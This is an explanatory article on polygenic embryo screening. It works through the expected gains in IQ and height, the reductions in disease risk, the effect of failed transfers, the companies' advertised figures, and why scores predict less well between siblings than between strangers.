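The gain shrinks with the woman's age because fewer of her embryos are usable. According to Karavani and colleagues, about 35% of embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes when the woman is 35, and 60% when she is 40. A 40-year-old with ten embryos can expect to choose from four, for a gain of 4.8 points. If half of her transfers fail, the gain falls to 2.4 points.

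### How often is the higher-scoring embryo the right one?

An average gain doesn't tell parents how far to trust a single choice. Suppose that a couple has two embryos and that both would grow into healthy adults. The chance that the one with the higher score would also have the higher IQ is

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between siblings' score differences and their IQ differences, and the arcsine is in radians. If siblings' IQs have a correlation of 0.5, then half of the variance in IQ lies within families, the same share as for scores, and $r$ is simply the within-family effect. With an effect of 0.436, the higher-scoring sibling has the higher IQ about 64% of the time. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time. If the effect is half as large, the figure is 57%. To be right three times out of four, a score would have to explain half of the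 variation in IQ, well over twice what Nucleus reports.

The higher-scoring of two embryos is more likely to have the higher IQ when their scores are far apart. Among ten embryos, the one with the highest score would grow up to have a higher IQ than the one with the lowest score about 85% of the time.

Under the same assumptions, choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos gives a child who is, on average, 7 points above the mean for all the children the couple could have had. The 95% range runs from about 12 points below that mean to 27 above, and slightly less than one chosen child in four would fall below it. Most of the spread comes from genetic differences that the score misses and from everything that happens after conception.

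The Infinitesimal points out that when the same person takes an intelligence test twice, about 30 days apart, the two results differ by about 8 points on average, which is more than the likely gain from selection. So one couple could never tell from their child's test result whether the selection had worked. The gain could still be real, because over a large group the errors would mostly cancel and a shift of 7 points in the average would remain.

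### The 2019 test on real families

Before Karavani and colleagues published in *Cell* in November 2019, only two works had tried to calculate the gain, both using mathematics alone. Karavani's team derived a version of the formula and checked it against simulated embryos and real siblings.

The researchers used DNA from 102 Ashkenazi Jewish couples whose heights they knew and from 919 young Greek men who had taken cognitive tests. They matched people into couples and simulated 10 or 50 offspring for each by shuffling the pair's DNA, as happens when eggs and sperm form. For IQ, they paired the Greek men with one another, which makes no difference for the chromosomes they simulated. The polygenic scores explained 24.3% of the variation in height and 4.3% of the variation in IQ.

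Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos gave an average predicted gain of about 3 centimeters in height or 3 IQ points. With five embryos, the gain was about 2.5 centimeters or 2.5 points. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* notes that the matching numbers are a coincidence. The gain in height is about 40% of a standard deviation, while the gain in IQ is about a sixth of one, because the height score was much more accurate.

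Predicted gains varied among the simulated couples because some batches of embryos happened to contain a higher top score. With ten embryos, the middle half of couples had predicted IQ gains between 2.4 and 3.8 points. This range does not include uncertainty about how the child turns out.

The paper's most persuasive test used 28 real families with an average of nearly ten adult children each. The researchers treated each set of siblings as a batch of embryos, "chose" the one with the highest score for height, and compared that person's actual height with the family average. On average, the chosen siblings were taller than their family's mean by about as much as the theory predicted, but the results varied greatly between families. In some, the chosen sibling was as much as 10 centimeters above the mean, while in 5 of the 28 the chosen sibling was below it.

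The top scorer was the tallest sibling in only 7 families, though picking the tallest of ten people is hard. When the researchers repeatedly drew seven children from each family, the top scorer was the tallest about 31.5% of the time, compared with 33.4% predicted by theory and 14% for a random pick. Across families, the tallest child was on average 3 centimeters taller than the top scorer.

Twenty-eight families is a small sample, and the researchers could test only height this way. But they didn't have to wait decades for results, and the results support both parts of the argument, since the formula predicted the average well but was a poor guide to what any one family would get.

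### What better scores have changed

The "limited utility" in the paper's title rested partly on the polygenic scores of the time, and those for IQ have since improved a great deal. Nucleus's figure of 19% of variance explained is more than four times the 4.3% for the score Karavani and colleagues used. The gain from choosing among ten embryos grows with the square root of that percentage, so it has slightly more than doubled, from about 3 IQ points to about 7.

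The team had foreseen this, but expected it to take more data. They estimated that doubling the IQ gain, to about 7 points, would require a GWAS of around 10 million people. Nucleus reports reaching that gain with data from somewhat more than a million. When the best scores explained 3% to 6% of the variation in IQ, The Infinitesimal predicted that accuracy would probably stay at that level for some time. Even in 2024, Capalbo and colleagues left non-disease traits out of their review, partly because they expected screening for those traits to be of limited use.

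Some of the apparent progress may come from reporting how much variation a polygenic score explains in underlying ability rather than in test results. The Infinitesimal's follow-up post simulated 100,000 families and concluded that choosing among ten embryos could add at most six IQ points. It based this limit on a study of siblings, in which common variants directly explained 14% of the variation in cognitive test results. Nucleus's 19% is higher, but the 14% refers to test results, which include measurement error. If the tests were about as noisy as UK Biobank's, whose reliability is 61%, common variants would explain about 23% of the variation in underlying ability, and 19% would be possible. Radar Digital does not report whether Nucleus corrected its figure for test error.

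Herasight reports a within-family effect of 0.355 for results on the UK Biobank test and 0.456 after correcting for the test's unreliability. With five embryos, the first implies a gain of 4.4 points and the second 5.6. The corrected figure is more relevant to parents, but its accuracy depends on the estimate of the test's reliability. In July 2025, before Herasight published those effects, Astral Codex Ten gave the company's estimate for five embryos as six points.

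Height scores have less room to improve. Karavani and colleagues calculated that the gain from choosing among ten embryos would rise from 3 centimeters to about 4.2 if the score explained half of the variation in height, and to about 5.5 if it captured every genetic influence.

Better scores don't change the other two limits, the narrow spread among siblings and the small number of embryos. Karavani and colleagues estimated that 1,000 embryos would yield only about 1.7 times the gain from ten, but they used a rough approximation for $E_n$, and the exact value gives about 2.1 times. With Nucleus's score, the gain from 1,000 embryos would be 15 IQ points, which is about what a hurried reader of the company's advertising might expect from ten.

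## How much does choosing the lowest-risk embryo reduce disease?

A couple who choose among five embryos by IQ score can expect their child to gain a few IQ points. If they choose by disease score, a company may tell them that they can halve the child's risk of a disease. The disease scores aren't much more accurate than the IQ scores, and they vary just as little among siblings. The claims sound different because the IQ claim is about the average change in a trait, while the disease claim is about the change in how many people get the disease.

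### How a small shift can halve a risk

Nearly all estimates of the benefit use the liability threshold model. In this model, liability is the sum of everything that makes a person more or less likely to fall ill, including genes, habits and luck. It follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and people fall ill if their liability exceeds a threshold. If 1% of people get the disease, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean.

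A polygenic score explains some share of the variation in liability, $R^2$. When parents transfer the lowest-scoring of $n$ embryos, the child's risk is approximately

$$P(\text{ill}) \approx 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{t + E_n\sqrt{R^2/2}}{\sqrt{1 - (1 - V_n)R^2/2}}\right)$$

Here $t$ is the threshold and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $x$. $E_n$ is again the expected maximum of $n$ draws, and $V_n$ is the variance of that maximum (0.447 for five draws). The 2 comes from the halved variance among siblings.

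Schizophrenia has a prevalence of about 1%, and a polygenic score explains about 7% of liability to it. If a couple has five embryos, the embryos' scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.07/2}$, or 0.187, so the lowest is expected to be 1.163 × 0.187 = 0.218 below the couple's average. The numerator is therefore 2.326 + 0.218 = 2.544, and the denominator is 0.990 because selection slightly narrows the spread. Dividing puts the threshold 2.57 standard deviations above the mean, and 0.51% of a normal distribution lies beyond that.

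The risk has almost halved, although liability has moved by only about a fifth of a standard deviation, which would be 3 points on the IQ scale. This happens because most people with a rare disease are only just over the threshold. In this example, 45% of them are within 0.218 standard deviations of it.

Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues (2021) make the same point with IQ in *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*. Several of them had worked with Karavani on the earlier estimate that choosing among five embryos would gain 2.5 IQ points. If doctors counted an IQ below 70 as a disease, about a third of the people with it would have an IQ between 67.5 and 70, so a gain of 2.5 points would cut the number of cases by about a third.

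The example also shows a weakness in counting cases. A child who would have had an IQ of 69 and instead has 71.5 no longer counts as a case, but the child's life is probably much the same. Lencz and colleagues warn that many medical thresholds are partly arbitrary too. Doctors diagnose high blood pressure and high cholesterol by a cutoff on a continuous measurement, and people just under it are nearly as unhealthy as people just over it. For such conditions, halving the number of diagnoses could prevent much less than half the harm. The problem is smaller for heart attacks, which either happen or don't.

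### One result in several forms

The relative risk reduction is the share of the original risk that selection removes, and the absolute risk reduction is the number of percentage points it removes. Dividing 1 by the absolute reduction, written as a fraction, gives the number of selections needed to prevent one case. The table compares the worked example with type 2 diabetes, using a prevalence of 20% and a score that explains 17% of liability, which Lencz and colleagues took as the most that common variants could explain.

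| Lowest of five embryos | Rare disease (1%) | Type 2 diabetes (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without and with selection | 1% and 0.51% | 20% and 11.3% |
| Relative reduction | 49% | 43% |
| Absolute reduction | 0.49 points | 8.7 points |
| Chance of avoiding the disease | 99% and 99.5% | 80% and 88.7% |
| Selections per case avoided | about 200 | about 12 |

Selection prevents about 17 times as many cases of diabetes as of the rare disease, but an advertiser who quotes relative reductions would make the rare disease look like the better case for screening. Among 200 children whose parents selected against the rare disease, one develops it instead of two, and the other 198 would have avoided it without selection.

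At Genomic Prediction's 2025 price of $3,250 for five embryos, the 200 selections needed to prevent one case of schizophrenia would cost about $650,000 in testing fees. This figure is more informative than "49% lower risk," though it overstates the cost of preventing one case because the fee also covers testing for other diseases.

All of these forms are correct, but a couple deciding whether to pay for screening mostly need the absolute reduction, because they can compare it with the cost and the risks of IVF. The relative reduction is useful for roughly estimating the benefit to a family with a different starting risk.

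### Picking the lowest score or avoiding the highest

Genomic Prediction originally flagged only embryos whose polygenic score for a disease was in the top 2%. Doctors would use the scores similarly in adults, to find the few people who most need monitoring or treatment. Lencz and colleagues compared this strategy, which excludes high-risk embryos and picks at random from the rest, with choosing the embryo with the lowest score.

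With five embryos and a score explaining up to 10% of liability, excluding embryos with scores in the top 2% reduced the relative risk of disease by less than 10%, whatever the prevalence. Choosing the embryo with the lowest score reduced it by more than 20% in every scenario tested, and by about half when the score explained 10% of liability and the disease affected up to 5% of people.

Excluding high-risk embryos does so little partly because it rarely changes the choice. A batch of five embryos contains, on average, 0.1 embryos in the top 2% of risk scores, so at least nine couples in ten would have nothing to exclude. Having more embryos doesn't help much, because a couple with nothing to exclude still picks at random.

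The other reason is that most cases come from people with unremarkable scores. In the worked example, the top 2% of scorers have about four times the average risk, yet they account for only about 8% of cases. Replacing all of these high scorers with random people from the other 98% would lower the overall risk from 1% to 0.94%. Excluding high-scoring embryos lowers it even less, because the replacement is a sibling and tends to have a high score too.

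Excluding more than the top 2% of scores reduces risk further, with the greatest benefit when parents rule out roughly the top quarter to half, but choosing the lowest score reduces it more. Even if a score explained 30% of liability, which may be the most that is realistic for the foreseeable future, excluding the top 2% would reduce a 1% risk by only a fifth, while choosing the lowest of five embryos would reduce it by about four fifths.

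Choosing the lowest-scoring embryo reduces disease more than only excluding those with very high scores, but it is harder to present as ordinary medicine. A clinic that excludes an embryo in the top 2% can say it is avoiding an unusual danger, whereas one that chooses the lowest score is ranking embryos that are mostly at ordinary risk. Lencz and colleagues note that worries about eugenics may be especially acute when embryos are chosen this way.

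The researchers checked their formulas with DNA from about 2,500 Ashkenazi Jews (about 900 with schizophrenia) and about 250 New Yorkers (about 150 with Crohn's disease). For each disease, they randomly paired people into 5,000 virtual couples and simulated up to 20 embryos per couple. Choosing the lowest-risk embryo of five cut the predicted risk of either disease by up to 45%, slightly less than the formulas implied, because the simulated siblings' scores varied a little less than expected. The result supports the genetic half of the model, but it can't show whether the embryos would have fallen ill, because the researchers had to predict illness from the scores.

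### Failed transfers and family history

The figures so far assume that every embryo would become a child if transferred. *PEStimate* (Klausner, Revital and colleagues, 2026) presents a free online calculator that drops this assumption. Lencz is a co-author, and the calculator extends his team's model. According to the paper, all earlier estimates, including those from the companies' own calculators, overstated the benefit because they ignored failed transfers.

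In the worked example, suppose that each of the five embryos has a 50% chance of leading to a birth and that at least one does. Selection then lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.70%, a relative reduction of 30% instead of the uncorrected 49%, and preventing one case takes about 330 selections. Putting the average number of potential births into the old formula would still overestimate the reduction. Each additional potential birth adds less than the one before, so couples with fewer than average lose more than couples with more than average gain.

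Family history changes the starting risk. Lencz and colleagues considered a disease with a prevalence of 5% and a score that explained 10% of the variance in liability. If one parent has the disease, the child's risk is 10.0%, and choosing the lowest-risk embryo of five reduces it to 5.8%. For a couple with no known family history, the same choice reduces the risk from 5% to about 2.7%. The relative reduction is slightly smaller when a parent is affected, but the absolute reduction is nearly twice as large.

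The calculator's example for schizophrenia is less encouraging. One parent has the disease, the couple expects four chromosomally normal embryos on average, and half of transfers succeed. Selection lowers the child's risk by 1.5 percentage points, from 7.95% to 6.43%, so avoiding one case takes about 66 selections. The remaining risk is still more than seven times the population average of 0.87%. Klausner and colleagues assume that genes account for 81% of the variation in liability but that the score captures only 7%, so the test misses most of the genetic risk the parent may pass on.

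Selection works better against type 1 diabetes, where the score explains about 25% of liability. In another example, both parents have high scores and already have a child with the disease. With five embryos and the same 50% success rate, selection lowers the next child's risk from 4.45% to 2.24%, so about 45 selections would prevent one case.

In a third example, an infertile couple have two embryos that would each lead to a birth, and want only to avoid the top 10% of scores for coronary artery disease. This lowers their child's risk from 8.3% to 7.91%. Choosing the lower-scoring embryo would have lowered it to about 6.9%, at no extra cost.

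A couple's own scores matter as well as their medical histories. When parents score high for a disease, their embryos usually do too, and choosing the lowest-scoring embryo prevents more cases in absolute terms. The relative reduction varies little between couples, so its large average doesn't depend on a few unusual families.

### Tests on siblings and real embryos

Researchers can test selection against disease much as Karavani and colleagues tested selection for height, by choosing among adult siblings with known medical histories. Treff, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Preimplantation Genetic Testing for Polygenic Disease Relative Risk Reduction*, did this with 11,883 sibling pairs from UK Biobank. Most of the team worked for Genomic Prediction. They trained scores for 11 diseases on other participants and combined them into one health index. In each same-sex pair, they selected the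 sibling with the better index, then compared the selected siblings' disease rates with those expected from a random choice.

The selected siblings had less disease of every kind tested, but the strength of the evidence varied. Chance is very unlikely to explain the reductions in coronary artery disease, heart attack, high cholesterol, hypertension and type 2 diabetes in either sex. The reductions in breast cancer and type 1 diabetes were also statistically significant, as was the reduction in prostate cancer, though more narrowly. The reductions in melanoma and testicular cancer were not significant, and the reduction in basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, was significant only in men. An earlier company study of 2,601 families found that choosing a sibling by score cut the incidence of type 1 diabetes by 45% to 72%.

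This comparison is evidence that scores can pick out the healthier of two siblings, and it doesn't rely on the liability model. It is also conservative in some respects, because a couple with five viable embryos has more to choose from than a pair of siblings, and ranking by a combined index probably reduces each disease less than ranking by that disease alone. But the participants were white British residents and unusually healthy. About 8.0% of the women had had breast cancer, compared with a lifetime risk of 12.3% in the general population.

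A hospital in Changsha, China, has since tested a breast cancer score and its effect on actual embryo choices. In *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) recruited 184 Han Chinese sisters, 74 with breast cancer and 110 without. None carried a known high-risk mutation. The unaffected sisters were already older than their affected sisters had been at diagnosis, so it is less likely that they were just too young to have developed the disease.

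The best of three scores, built from 263 variants and adjusted for Asian populations, had an AUROC of 0.60, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.52 to 0.68. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen woman with the disease has a higher score than a randomly chosen woman without it, so 0.5 would be a coin toss. Women in the top 10% of scores had about four times the odds of breast cancer of the others, but that group contained only about 18 women. The interval runs from 1.7 to 9.6. (The abstract gives a narrower one, which belongs to the top 20%.)

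The team then calculated scores for 1,722 embryos from 310 IVF cycles. The couples were trying to avoid passing on single-gene diseases, and such couples tend to have more usable embryos than other patients. Even so, only 55% of cycles at the hospital produced three or more embryos suitable for transfer. In a typical cycle, the highest and lowest scores were about 25 percentile points apart.

Wang and colleagues compared choosing the embryo with the lowest polygenic score for breast cancer with choosing the one that looked best under the microscope. The embryo chosen by score scored on average 12 percentile points lower, or 10 points lower once the team also excluded embryos with the wrong number of chromosomes. Appearance had no detectable relationship with the score, so choosing by appearance amounted to picking at random with respect to breast cancer.

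A drop of 10 to 12 points is about what theory predicts for a choice between just two embryos. By a rough calculation, a drop of that size would lower a daughter's risk of breast cancer by roughly an eighth if the score's AUROC is 0.60. The researchers stress that they measured a change in scores rather than in health. Still, the estimated reduction is far less than half, and these patients had better prospects than most.

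Their data also show how much the parents' scores limit the choice. When both parents were in the top fifth for breast cancer risk, 71% of their embryos were too. When at least one parent was in the bottom fifth, only 7% of embryos were in the top fifth.

### How the scores fare as a screening test

In *Polygenic risk score for embryo selection* (2022), Polyakov, Amor and colleagues, a group based at the University of Melbourne, applied an established set of medical criteria for screening tests to embryo scores. The criteria ask whether a test reads the DNA correctly, whether the result predicts the disease, whether using the test improves health, and whether it is ethically acceptable. The group concluded that the scores might meet the first criterion after more research but failed the other three, and recommended that clinics offer them only in research studies. The group did not oppose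 selection in principle, and one member, the philosopher Julian Savulescu, is known for arguing that parents should choose the child expected to have the best life.

Their main objection is that nobody can show a benefit, because the outcomes are decades away. The sibling studies partly address this by testing the scores on diseases that have already occurred, but they can't address the group's further worry that today's embryos will grow up in a different environment. In *Want a tall, smart child?*, an article for general readers, Polyakov (2026) repeats that the benefits for late-onset diseases can't yet be examined.

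The group also cites Lencz and colleagues to say that modeling found extremely limited utility for schizophrenia and Crohn's disease. That is fair for the absolute reductions in risk, which are at most about half a percentage point for couples without a family history. But it leaves out the relative reductions of up to 45%, and common diseases such as diabetes, where the absolute reduction is much larger. The companies make the opposite omission when they quote only relative figures, which Polyakov and colleagues say commonly misleads parents.

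A less familiar objection is that parents who choose by total disease risk would tend to choose girls, unless the company adjusts for sex. Men have higher rates of several diseases, including heart disease, stroke and type 2 diabetes, and the group argues that an embryo's sex probably affects its overall risk more than its polygenic scores do.

Their strongest argument applies to fertile couples who go through IVF only for the scores. They estimate that the added medical risk to a child from IVF is probably around 1%. A couple with no family history of schizophrenia would be accepting that risk to lower their child's chance of the disease by half a percentage point or less. The two risks aren't equally serious, so the figures don't settle the matter, but they are weak support for elective IVF. For type 2 diabetes, or in a family with a strong history of disease, the benefit could outweigh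 the added risk. The objection mostly doesn't apply to couples who are having IVF and a biopsy anyway.

### What the companies' numbers assume

Genomic Prediction's online calculator has advertised a 38% reduction in the risk of type 2 diabetes from choosing among five embryos. Astral Codex Ten repeated a similar claim in absolute terms, that the risk falls from 30% to 20%. According to its rival Herasight, the calculator compares five unrelated people, whose scores vary more than siblings' scores do, and Genomic Prediction discloses this in small print. Klausner and colleagues, who don't sell tests, make the same criticism. Herasight calculated that the reduction for siblings is about 27%. The formula above gives the same answer if the score explains about 9% of liability, and the formula can also allow for failed transfers.

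| What the five candidates are | Diabetes risk, starting from 31% | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated people | 19% | 38% | 12 points |
| Sibling embryos, all of which would be born | 23% | 27% | 8 points |
| Sibling embryos, each with a 50% chance of birth | 26% | 16% | 5 points |

A reduction of 5 percentage points is still worth having, since it means one case avoided for about every 20 selections, but it is less than half the reduction the company advertised.

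A later paper from the company, *Polygenic Health Index, General Health, and Pleiotropy* (Widen, Lello and colleagues, 2022), reports reductions of more than 40% for coronary artery disease, heart attack and type 2 diabetes. These figures involve the same substitution, because they come from choosing the best of five unrelated people by a combined health index. The team also ran a more relevant test on 21,539 sibling pairs and 969 trios. By Herasight's reading, that test found no statistically significant reduction for 11 of the 20 diseases.

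Nucleus Genomics said in an October 2025 press release that couples with five embryos could expect a reduction of more than 50% in common diseases such as Alzheimer's, diabetes and cancers. The release omitted the starting risks and the fact that the reduction was relative. The company's scientific paper, *Within- and Between-Family Validation of Nine Polygenic Risk Scores*, is more modest, with relative reductions of 27% to 67% depending on the disease. These figures are for five chromosomally normal embryos and parents of European ancestry.

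Even the score that explains the most liability, Nucleus's score for type 2 diabetes (22.9%), only just supports the headline claim. If the lifetime risk is 20%, choosing the lowest-risk embryo of five cuts that risk by about 50%, assuming any of the five would lead to a birth if transferred. If the lifetime risk is 30%, the cut is 43%. If half of transfers fail, a 20% risk falls by about 30%, to 14%. For a disease with a lifetime risk of 12%, about the American figure for breast cancer, a 50% reduction would require a score that explained roughly 17% of liability, again assuming that no transfer would fail.

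Herasight's claim is easier to interpret because it gives the starting risk and the reduction in percentage points. If both parents have type 2 diabetes, their child's lifetime risk is about 50%, and choosing among ten embryos lowers it to between 30% and 40%, depending on ancestry. That would prevent one case for every five to eight selections, fewer selections per case than in any other example here. But the estimate applies to an unusual family with an unusually large number of embryos, and Herasight's calculator also assumed that all of them could be born.

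All of these estimates also assume that the score predicts differences between siblings as well as the quoted $R^2$ implies. Lencz and colleagues call their results an upper bound partly for this reason. Orchid's *Using Genetic Risk Scores to compare disease risk within families* claims that its scores remain effective among siblings. If a score explained only half as much of the variance in liability within families as its published accuracy suggests, the 49% reduction in the worked example would fall to about 37%, even if each of the five embryos were certain to lead to a birth if transferred.

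## Why do scores predict less well between siblings than between strangers?

Companies train polygenic scores mostly on people from different families, but parents choosing an embryo are comparing siblings. For some traits, the scores predict much less well between siblings. Part of what a score predicts among strangers comes from things that all of a couple's children share, so the couple can't choose between embryos on that basis.

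### What siblings have in common

Population stratification means that groups with different ancestry also live in different circumstances. Suppose a variant is more common in the north of a country than in the south, because of who settled where, and northern children stay at school longer. A GWAS will link the variant to schooling even if the variant has no biological effect. Analysts adjust for ancestry to prevent this, but the adjustment can miss recent, local differences. Two siblings have the same ancestors and usually grow up in the same town, so a variant like this can't predict which of them will stay at school longer.

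Parents' genes can also affect a child through the home, which geneticists call an indirect genetic effect. A mother whose variants helped her through university may earn more and read more to her children. All of her children benefit, whether or not they inherited the variants. Among strangers, though, children who carry the variants do better partly because their mothers tend to carry them too. Researchers can detect this effect by looking at the gene versions that a parent did not pass on. *Interpreting polygenic score effects in sibling analysis* (Fletcher, Wu and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which those versions still predicted the children's schooling.

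Under assortative mating, tall people tend to have children with tall people, and their children tend to inherit height-raising variants from both parents, scattered over all the chromosomes. Someone who carries one such variant on chromosome 1 is then more likely to carry others on chromosome 7. Because a GWAS tests variants one at a time, its estimate for the first variant includes part of the effect of the others. According to *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations* (Tan, Jayashankar and colleagues, 2025), if the genetic components of partners' heights have a correlation of $r$, the GWAS eventually overstates each effect by a factor of $1/(1-r)$. A correlation of 0.1 would inflate the effects by 11%. This inflation disappears in comparisons between siblings, because a parent passes on each chromosome independently of the rest.

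Education shows how entangled these sources can be. *Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families* (Okbay, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared the polygenic scores of partners in nearly 2,500 British couples. Partners' years of schooling correlated at 0.43. If people had matched on schooling alone, their education scores should have correlated at about 0.03, but the actual correlation was 0.175. Partners must therefore also resemble each other in other characteristics associated with the score. Shared ancestry explained some of the excess and cognitive ability a little more. The team suspects that personality, social class and where people lived when they were courting may explain much of the rest. For height, partners' scores were only slightly more alike than matching on height would predict.

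Assortative mating also makes siblings' scores more alike, so a couple has less variation to choose from. *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction* (Selzam, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) reports that fraternal twins' scores had a correlation of 0.54 for intelligence and 0.57 for education, compared with 0.50 expected under random mating. At 0.54, the gain in IQ from choosing the top embryo would be about 4% smaller than under random mating, before counting any loss of predictive power.

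### Two regressions and a ratio

To measure that loss, researchers fit two regressions to the same siblings. The first ignores who is related to whom:

$$y_{if} = a + \beta_p S_{if} + e_{if}$$

Here $y_{if}$ is the trait of person $i$ in family $f$, $S_{if}$ is that person's polygenic score, and $\beta_p$ is the population effect. The second regression gives every family its own baseline, $a_f$, which statisticians call a family fixed effect:

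$$y_{if} = a_f + \beta_w S_{if} + e_{if}$$

The baseline absorbs whatever siblings share, including their ancestry, their parents' genes and their home, so the second regression estimates the within-family effect, $\beta_w$. If the trait is height and each family has two siblings, $\beta_w$ is how much taller the higher-scoring sibling is, on average, for each unit of difference in score. The attenuation ratio is $\beta_w/\beta_p$.

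An invented example with three families shows how far apart the two effects can be.

| Family | Lower-scoring sibling | Higher-scoring sibling |
|---|---|---|
| A | Score −1.5, IQ 89 | Score −0.5, IQ 91 |
| B | Score −0.5, IQ 99 | Score 0.5, IQ 101 |
| C | Score 0.5, IQ 109 | Score 1.5, IQ 111 |

If we treat these six people as strangers, the score appears to predict IQ very well. The best-fitting line rises by 7.8 IQ points per unit of score and explains 83% of the variation in IQ. But within every family, a sibling whose score is one unit higher has an IQ only 2 points higher. The attenuation ratio is 2 divided by 7.8, or 0.26. If the parents in family B had chosen between their two children as embryos and used the population effect to predict the gain, they would have expected nearly 8 points and got 2.

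A ratio of 0.5 halves the expected gain from selection. The share of variation explained falls faster, with the square of the ratio.

### Height loses little, education loses a lot

Selzam and colleagues tested eight traits in the Twins Early Development Study (TEDS), which recruited twins born in England and Wales between 1994 and 1996. Fraternal twins are as genetically similar as other full siblings but are the same age, so age differences and changes in the family's circumstances over time can't distort the comparison. The slope relating score to trait was lower within families than between them, by 48% for intelligence at about age 11, 49% for exam grades at 16, and 12% for height at 22.

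These percentages compare the within-family slope with the slope through the family averages, which is steeper than the population effect, so they are not attenuation ratios. In the invented example, the line through the three averages rises 10 points per unit instead of 7.8. Converted to attenuation ratios, the results are roughly 0.58 for intelligence, 0.57 for grades and 0.91 for height.

One of their side results shows how a score can reflect family background. Children with a higher polygenic score for body mass index (BMI) got lower exam grades, but 83% of that association disappeared in comparisons between twins. Most of the association would therefore not apply to a couple who picked an embryo with a low BMI score in the hope of better grades, because their embryos share the same family background.

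Larger studies give the same ordering of traits. In *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects* (2022), Howe, Nivard and colleagues pooled data on 178,086 siblings from 19 studies and examined 25 traits. They selected variants associated with each trait in UK Biobank participants who weren't in the sibling sample, then estimated the same variants' effects among the siblings, with and without adjusting for the family's average number of copies. If one sibling has two copies of a variant and the other has one, the average is 1.5, and the within-family estimate uses only the deviations of +0.5 and −0.5.

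Okbay and colleagues tested whole scores instead of selected variants, in about 53,000 people with a genotyped sibling and 3,500 with both parents genotyped. Adjusting for both parents' scores measures the same effect as comparing siblings, because the remaining differences in score come from which of the parents' gene variants each child inherited by chance.

| Trait | Attenuation ratio, Okbay and colleagues | Share of population effect left between siblings, Howe and colleagues |
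|---|---|---|
| BMI | 0.96 | No clear loss |
| Height | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Cognitive ability | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Years of schooling | 0.56 | 0.53 |

The two columns agree closely, but they aren't fully independent because both teams used siblings from UK Biobank. For schooling, a ratio of 0.56 means only 31% of the variation the score explains among strangers comes from the child's own inherited DNA. The education score's ratio was about as low for other traits, averaging 0.59 across 22 of them, from health measurements to cognition.

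Howe's team also found large losses for depressive symptoms (50%), age at first birth (52%) and number of children (67%), but these estimates are much less certain. The interval for depressive symptoms runs from 18% to 82%. The loss for smoking was 19%. Seventeen traits showed little sign of loss, including systolic blood pressure, LDL cholesterol and a standard measure of long-term blood sugar.

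That is reassuring for buyers of disease scores, because several of these measurements are risk factors for heart disease or diabetes. The evidence is indirect, however, because Okbay and colleagues had too few families to test diseases themselves. If a score for a disease that affects 1% of people explains 7% of liability and has an attenuation ratio of 0.9, choosing the lowest-scoring of five embryos would cut the risk by about 45% instead of 49%, a loss that matters less than failed transfers do.

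### What causes the loss

Researchers disagree about which source matters most. Selzam and colleagues attributed the gap for intelligence and grades to the home, because adjusting for the family's socioeconomic status closed most of it. Howe's team leaned toward assortative mating or indirect genetic effects, because the loss for schooling and height looked about the same across variants. Both tend to inflate effects proportionally, whereas stratification distorts some variants much more than others. The team also found no loss for height in a large Chinese biobank, perhaps because Chinese couples match less on height.

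Tan and colleagues reached a different answer with a stricter method. They combined 17 studies of families, inferred the DNA of missing parents from their children's, and estimated each variant's direct effect, the effect of carrying it oneself. The share of variation in ordinary GWAS effects that was unrelated to direct effects was about 10% for height and BMI, 48% for schooling and 59% for depressive symptoms. Because this component looks like noise rather than proportional inflation, they think the most likely main cause is stratification that remains after the standard adjustment for ancestry.

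The two results may be compatible. Howe's team looked at variants with strong associations, whose real effects are much larger than the distortion. Tan's team looked across the genome, where most variants have little or no effect and even slight stratification makes up much of the estimate. Polygenic scores typically use hundreds of thousands of these weak variants, so the genome-wide result is probably the better guide to them. That result also raises doubts about some traits that seemed safe, such as diastolic blood pressure, which was among 13 traits for which ordinary GWAS effects had a correlation below 0.75 with direct effects.

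Parents don't need to know why a score predicts less well between siblings, because the attenuation ratio includes the effect of every cause. A company trying to build a better score does need to know, because more precise ancestry adjustment would help against stratification but would do nothing about effects that come through the home.

### The dispute over intelligence

For cognitive ability, the published ratios range from about 0.5 to nearly 1. In 2025 the TEDS researchers repeated their comparison using newer scores and followed the twins from age 7 to 25. They had DNA from 3,306 fraternal pairs, and at a typical age about 1,060 of those pairs had taken the intelligence tests. They concluded that differences between families account for roughly half of what the score predicts.

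Herasight got a very different result when it validated its own intelligence score. It used 4,642 pairs of the UK Biobank siblings it had set aside, all with results on the short reasoning test, and 736 pairs of the American children it had tested the score on, from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study.

| Sample | Age | Population effect | Within-family effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
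| TEDS | 7 to 10 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| TEDS | 12 to 16 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| TEDS | 25 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| UK Biobank | Middle-aged and older | 0.406 | 0.355 | 0.88 |
| ABCD | 9 to 10 | 0.380 | 0.363 | 0.96 |

The American figure adds little because its 95% interval is wide, from about 0.70 to 1.22. The UK Biobank interval is much narrower, from 0.78 to 0.97, and a rough calculation for the twins at ages 12 to 16 gives an interval of 0.36 to 0.68. These last two intervals don't overlap, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two British samples.

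Noisy tests don't explain the difference either, because random error lowers the population and within-family effects by the same proportion and leaves their ratio unchanged. The type of test might matter, since UK Biobank's questions are verbal and numerical while the twins also did nonverbal puzzles. But even for verbal ability alone, the twins' ratio at age 25 was 0.57, far below 0.88.

Age is a more obvious explanation, but two results count against it. Parents shape a child's surroundings more than a 60-year-old's, so indirect genetic effects could fade with age and the ratio could rise. Yet the twins' ratio didn't rise between ages 7 and 25, and the American children had the highest ratio of all, although they should show the strongest effects of home.

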